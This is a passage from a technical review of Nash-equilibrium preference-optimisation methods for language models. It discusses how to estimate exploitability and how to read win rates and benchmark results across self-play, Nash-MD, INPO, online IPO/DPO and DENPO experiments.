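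In the earlier cycle with τ = 0.1, the best response to μ was (0.45, 0.49, 0.06). With μ as the opponent, the quantity is 0.52 for all three responses. With the policy itself as the opponent, it is 0.51 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.57 for C. Because these values differ, the policy is not the equilibrium.

The test needs many comparisons. With 100 yes-or-no verdicts per response, the standard error can be as high as 0.05, nearly the size of the differences in this example. The test also covers only responses that the policy produces, so a policy that always gives the same response passes both versions, even if another response would easily beat it.

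### Putting a number on exploitability

In a small game, exploitability can be computed exactly. For the regularised game it is

τ log Σ π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π) / τ ) + τ KL(π, π_ref) − 1/2, summed over all responses y.

This comes to about 0.008 for the policy above. Tiapkin and colleagues could track exploitability throughout training in their synthetic game because each prompt had a fixed list of possible responses.

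For a language model, the sum runs over every possible text. Sampling from π_ref usually gives an estimate that is far too low. At τ = 0.008, a response that always beats π has e^62.5 times the weight of one that ties with it, but if that response is rare, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

The practical alternative is to freeze the trained policy, use it as μ, and train a new policy to beat it. If the new policy wins 58% of comparisons on fresh prompts, the unpenalised exploitability is at least 0.08. If it wins only 50%, that is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because training may have failed to find a stronger opponent. For the regularised game, the calculation has to include both players' KL penalties. Otherwise, even a regularised equilibrium can look exploitable.

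Letting existing policies play each other takes fewer resources. Saved checkpoints, policies from other methods and best-of-n samples can all serve as opponents, and the strongest of them gives a lower bound on exploitability. Picking the strongest of many inflates the estimate, though. If 20 opponents each have a true win rate of 50% against the policy and each is measured on 1,000 comparisons, the highest measured win rate will still be about 53% on average. The developer should measure the chosen opponent again on new comparisons.

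Averages over prompts can hide weaknesses too. Suppose one opponent wins 60% of comparisons against the policy on coding prompts and 40% on essay prompts, and another does the reverse. If there are equal numbers of coding and essay prompts, both opponents tie with the policy overall. A third opponent that copies the stronger of the two on each kind of prompt wins 60% overall.

### What a benchmark with one baseline measures

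Many papers report results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used to test INPO, AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 questions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. Arena-Hard does the same for 500 technical questions, with an older GPT-4 as the baseline. Each score therefore estimates P(π ≻ μ), where μ is one particular GPT-4 model. This is the fixed-opponent objective without its penalty, so the policy that maximises it is a best response to that GPT-4 model, and a perfect equilibrium could score lower. MT-Bench, another common test, has a judge grade answers from 1 to 10, with no opponent.

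A policy's average win rate over several opponents is its win rate against an even mixture of them, so adding more baselines to the average doesn't make it a measure of equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* averages results this way, and five of its eight opponents are the same starting model sampled at different temperatures. The policy's lowest win rate against any of the eight would be a better indicator of exploitability than the average.

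A benchmark score below 50% can still show that a policy is not an unpenalised equilibrium, because an unpenalised equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every opponent. INPO's best AlpacaEval score, 41.5%, would imply an exploitability of at least 0.085 under the benchmark's judge. This figure is rough, because AlpacaEval adjusts its scores for length and the INPO policy was trained with a different judge and a KL penalty.

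### Signs of trouble

If win rates against a fixed set of checkpoints rise and then fall during training, that suggests the policy is cycling. In the self-play run tabulated earlier, every policy beat its predecessor, but the policy at step 8 won only 44% of comparisons with the starting policy.

If a policy does better against the starting model but loses to more recent policies, this suggests that it has specialised in beating an old opponent.

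Longer answers are another warning sign, because judges often favour them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced INPO's reward model with a pairwise preference model, its Arena-Hard score rose from 34.0% to 38.3%, but its answers became 22% longer. They report a length-adjusted score for AlpacaEval but not for Arena-Hard. The KL penalty shortened answers by only 3–4%.

Gains may also disappear under a different judge. In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, the self-play policy scored 74% against the RLHF policy under the preference model used for training, but won 49% of comparisons under PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model from Google. The 74% includes KL penalties, but these can explain at most about 2.5 points of the difference. The RLHF policy scored 97.5% against the starting model after its own penalty, so a penalty above 2.5 points would imply a win rate above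 100%.

### The closest thing to a direct test

That same experiment is the closest thing in the literature to a test of one target against the other. The self-play, Nash-MD and fixed-opponent runs started from the same model and used the same preference model, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps of online training. They differed only in β, the weight of the starting model in the opponent. PaLM 2 judged 2,000 comparisons for every pair of policies, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

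| Policy | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against RLHF | Strongest opponent's win rate | Regularised score against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 59.2% | 0.981 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 0.986 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 57.5% | 0.983 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 53.0% | 0.982 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 63.1% | 0.979 |
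| Nash-MD, β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 63.8% | 0.970 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 76.2% | 0.967 |
| Fixed opponent (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.933 |

The last column is the training judge's score minus the KL penalty, which the fixed-opponent run was meant to maximise. That run scored lowest, at 0.933. A true best response to the starting model would score at least 0.986, since another policy reached that value. By the shortfall formula given earlier, the KL divergence of that run's policy from the best response was at least (0.986 − 0.933)/0.008, or about 6.6.

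So the poor result against RLHF says little about the fixed-opponent target, because the policy never got there. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that the policy overfitted the preference model while learning to beat the starting model. But that should have produced a high score from the training judge and a lower one from PaLM 2, and the training judge scored this policy lowest as well. Weak optimisation is a better explanation. (The paper's discussion also gives the 94% as a win rate against self-play. Its table shows that the 94% is against the starting model and that the policy won only 21% against self-play.)

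The choice of opponent may still have caused the weak optimisation, since comparisons with an easily beaten model give little training signal. The decline in the table as β rises from 0.5 to 1 fits this explanation. The decline is a reason not to train for long against a weak opponent, but a stronger μ or different settings might have prevented it. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all NLHF runs without tuning each one.

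The smaller differences are hard to interpret. Nash-MD beat self-play 59% of the time with β = 0.125, 50% with β = 0.25 and 55% with β = 0.375. The target should change smoothly with β, and the jumps between these win rates are larger than the error from sampling comparisons, so they probably reflect differences between training runs. If so, Nash-MD's lead over self-play at β = 0.125 could be partly luck.

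The table also shows that win rates against a weak baseline can be a poor guide to how policies compare with each other. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 and with β = 0.625 both beat the starting model 98.2% of the time, but the β = 0.125 version beat the other 64% of the time. RLHF had the highest win rate against the starting model, 99.0%, but lost to Nash-MD with β = 0.125 in 60% of comparisons.

The experiment also does not show that cycles mattered. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat all 13 other policies in the full comparison, but one would expect the best-trained policy to do so even if a single score fitted the preferences perfectly. Three lower-ranked policies formed a nominal cycle, in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one of the Nash-EMA policies, and that policy beat RLHF. All three win rates were between 51.0% and 51.2%, well within the margin of error.

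The comparison with RLHF involves several differences at once. RLHF used a reward model instead of a preference model, and Munos and colleagues chose the τ for RLHF in a separate search. They say the experiments are not meant to show that either approach is superior.

### The same methods after tuning

Calandriello and colleagues tuned each method separately on a similar summarisation task, with the same size of policy and preference model. They tried five values of τ, and two of β where it applied, and saved checkpoints for up to 30,000 steps. They then repeated the best setting with three random seeds. They again used PaLM 2 as the judge.

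| | Against online DPO | Against Nash-MD | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 52.0% | 72.7% |
| Nash-MD | 48.0% | – | 72.9% |

The standard deviation across pairs of seeds was at most 4.1 points. Online IPO also beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, a margin too small to show which is better.

Online IPO targets the regularised equilibrium, and Nash-MD with a small β targets almost the same policy, so online IPO's 62–38 win over Nash-MD is not evidence about the choice of target. The different losses and the separately chosen values of τ are more likely causes.

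Calandriello and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint, τ and β by its win rate against a single RLHF policy, so even for the equilibrium methods, the selection favoured beating one fixed opponent. They had chosen that RLHF policy by its performance against the starting model after only 10,000 steps. The wide margins over RLHF therefore partly reflect unequal tuning. The best Nash-MD policy beat RLHF 73–27 in their experiment, compared with 60–40 in the experiment of Munos and colleagues.

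Even comparisons at the same τ can be misleading. Calandriello and colleagues found that online IPO and online DPO performed similarly when τ was small, but IPO's results worsened much faster as τ grew. Online IPO also took longer to reach its best performance under heavier regularisation, so a short run with a large τ can make a method look worse than it is.

The comparison between online IPO and online DPO is more informative, since both use new responses and the same preference model but generally have different stationary points. It is still not a comparison with training against a fixed opponent, because online DPO's opponent also changes. The result also did not hold when Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, on example responses and then trained it with each method. In their experiment, online DPO beat online IPO, 52.8%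 to 47.2%.

In that experiment, a 2-billion-parameter judge guided training and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time and online IPO 56.3%, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points. Nash Prox's main addition to online IPO is the penalty towards a slowly moving target model, so the 56.3% is good evidence that this stabiliser helps, but not that targeting an equilibrium does, since both methods target one. Online DPO's win over online IPO also shows that a method with the right fixed point in theory does not necessarily produce a better policy after limited training.

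The starting model was again useless for ranking. All three methods beat it between 93.3% and 94.3% of the time, with overlapping intervals.

### Results on chat benchmarks

The INPO experiments separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the judge. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with INPO and with iterative DPO, using a Bradley–Terry reward model in one pair of runs and a pairwise preference model in the other.

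| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Iterative DPO | reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Iterative DPO | preference model | 28.5% | 30.6% | 8.28 |
| INPO | reward model | 37.5% | 34.0% | 8.37 |
| INPO | preference model | 41.5% | 38.3% | 8.35 |

With the reward model, INPO leads by 9.2 points on AlpacaEval and 9.8 on Arena-Hard. A reward model can't produce cyclic preferences, so INPO's lead in those runs can't come from handling them. Online data doesn't explain the lead either, because both methods generate new responses every round. The remaining possible explanations are the loss, the limit on how far the policy moves each round, and the tuning.

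If INPO's advantage came from general preferences, its lead should be larger with the preference model. The lead grows from 9.2 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval but shrinks from 9.8 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The benchmarks have only 805 and 500 questions, so both changes could easily be noise.

The advantage is also specific to tests of preference. On six academic benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge and school mathematics, INPO averaged 59.1, iterative DPO 58.7 and the starting model 54.9.

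Zhang and colleagues later reported that ONPO improved on the strongest competing method on AlpacaEval by 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and by 9.9% with Llama-3-8B. These gains are relative, so a 9.9% gain over a method that scores 40% is about four percentage points. The competitors included other methods for general preferences, so the result mainly concerns how to approach an equilibrium rather than whether to aim for one.

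The ONPO paper also gives reasons for caution about two older methods, DNO and SPPO. It describes the practical version of DNO, which uses the DPO loss, as iterative DPO, so good results from DNO are evidence for repeated DPO on well-chosen pairs, not specifically for the theoretical algorithm. The paper also calculates that SPPO needs more than 100 comparisons to estimate one response's win rate to within 0.1. In a group of eight responses, each response has only seven comparisons, and if each comparison gives a single verdict, the standard error can reach 0.19. Such noisy training targets could worsen SPPO's results even if it aims for the right equilibrium.

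As with ONPO, comparing COMAL and the multiplayer methods with INPO or SPPO can show which method trains better. Testing whether it is better to aim for a Nash equilibrium than to optimise against a fixed policy also requires a comparison with a well-tuned policy trained online against a fixed opponent.

### Tests from 2026

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained each configuration three times. The table gives average scores after three rounds. Two GPT-4 models judged the AlpacaEval responses.

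| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, step size × 8 | 30.2% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step size | 52.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, step size × 8 | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, DENPO has no advantage over INPO. Its best setting beats INPO's by 4.6 points under GPT-4o mini but only 2.1 under GPT-4 Turbo, and scores varied between runs by about a point. The table does show clearly that DENPO tolerates large steps, while INPO ends up below the starting model at those steps.

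The two best settings also have different targets. DENPO's large-step configuration uses a KL weight of 0.000625, a quarter of the default, so its equilibrium can lie further from the reference policy. The training data also differ, because INPO samples eight responses per prompt and discards the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins, while DENPO trains on one pair from every prompt.

INPO's lead over XPO, a version of online DPO with added exploration, resembles its earlier lead over iterative DPO. The training judge was again a reward model, so preference cycles cannot explain the lead. The comparison includes one configuration of XPO and four each of INPO and DENPO.

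*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* counted a win only if a response was both preferred and safer. Under this rule, two policies can each win less than half of their comparisons with each other, so 50% is not the break-even point. On the hardest eighth of 100 random prompts, online IPO won 27.1% of the time, Nash-MD 22.9% and an extragradient method 27.9%. The standard deviations were 8 to 12 points, so these results can't be used to rank the three methods.

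It does show how much the training set-up matters. The extragradient method was the paper's own retraining of EGPO. The model that EGPO's developers released used the same algorithm, but its win rate on the same prompts was 4.8%, about a sixth of the retrained model's.
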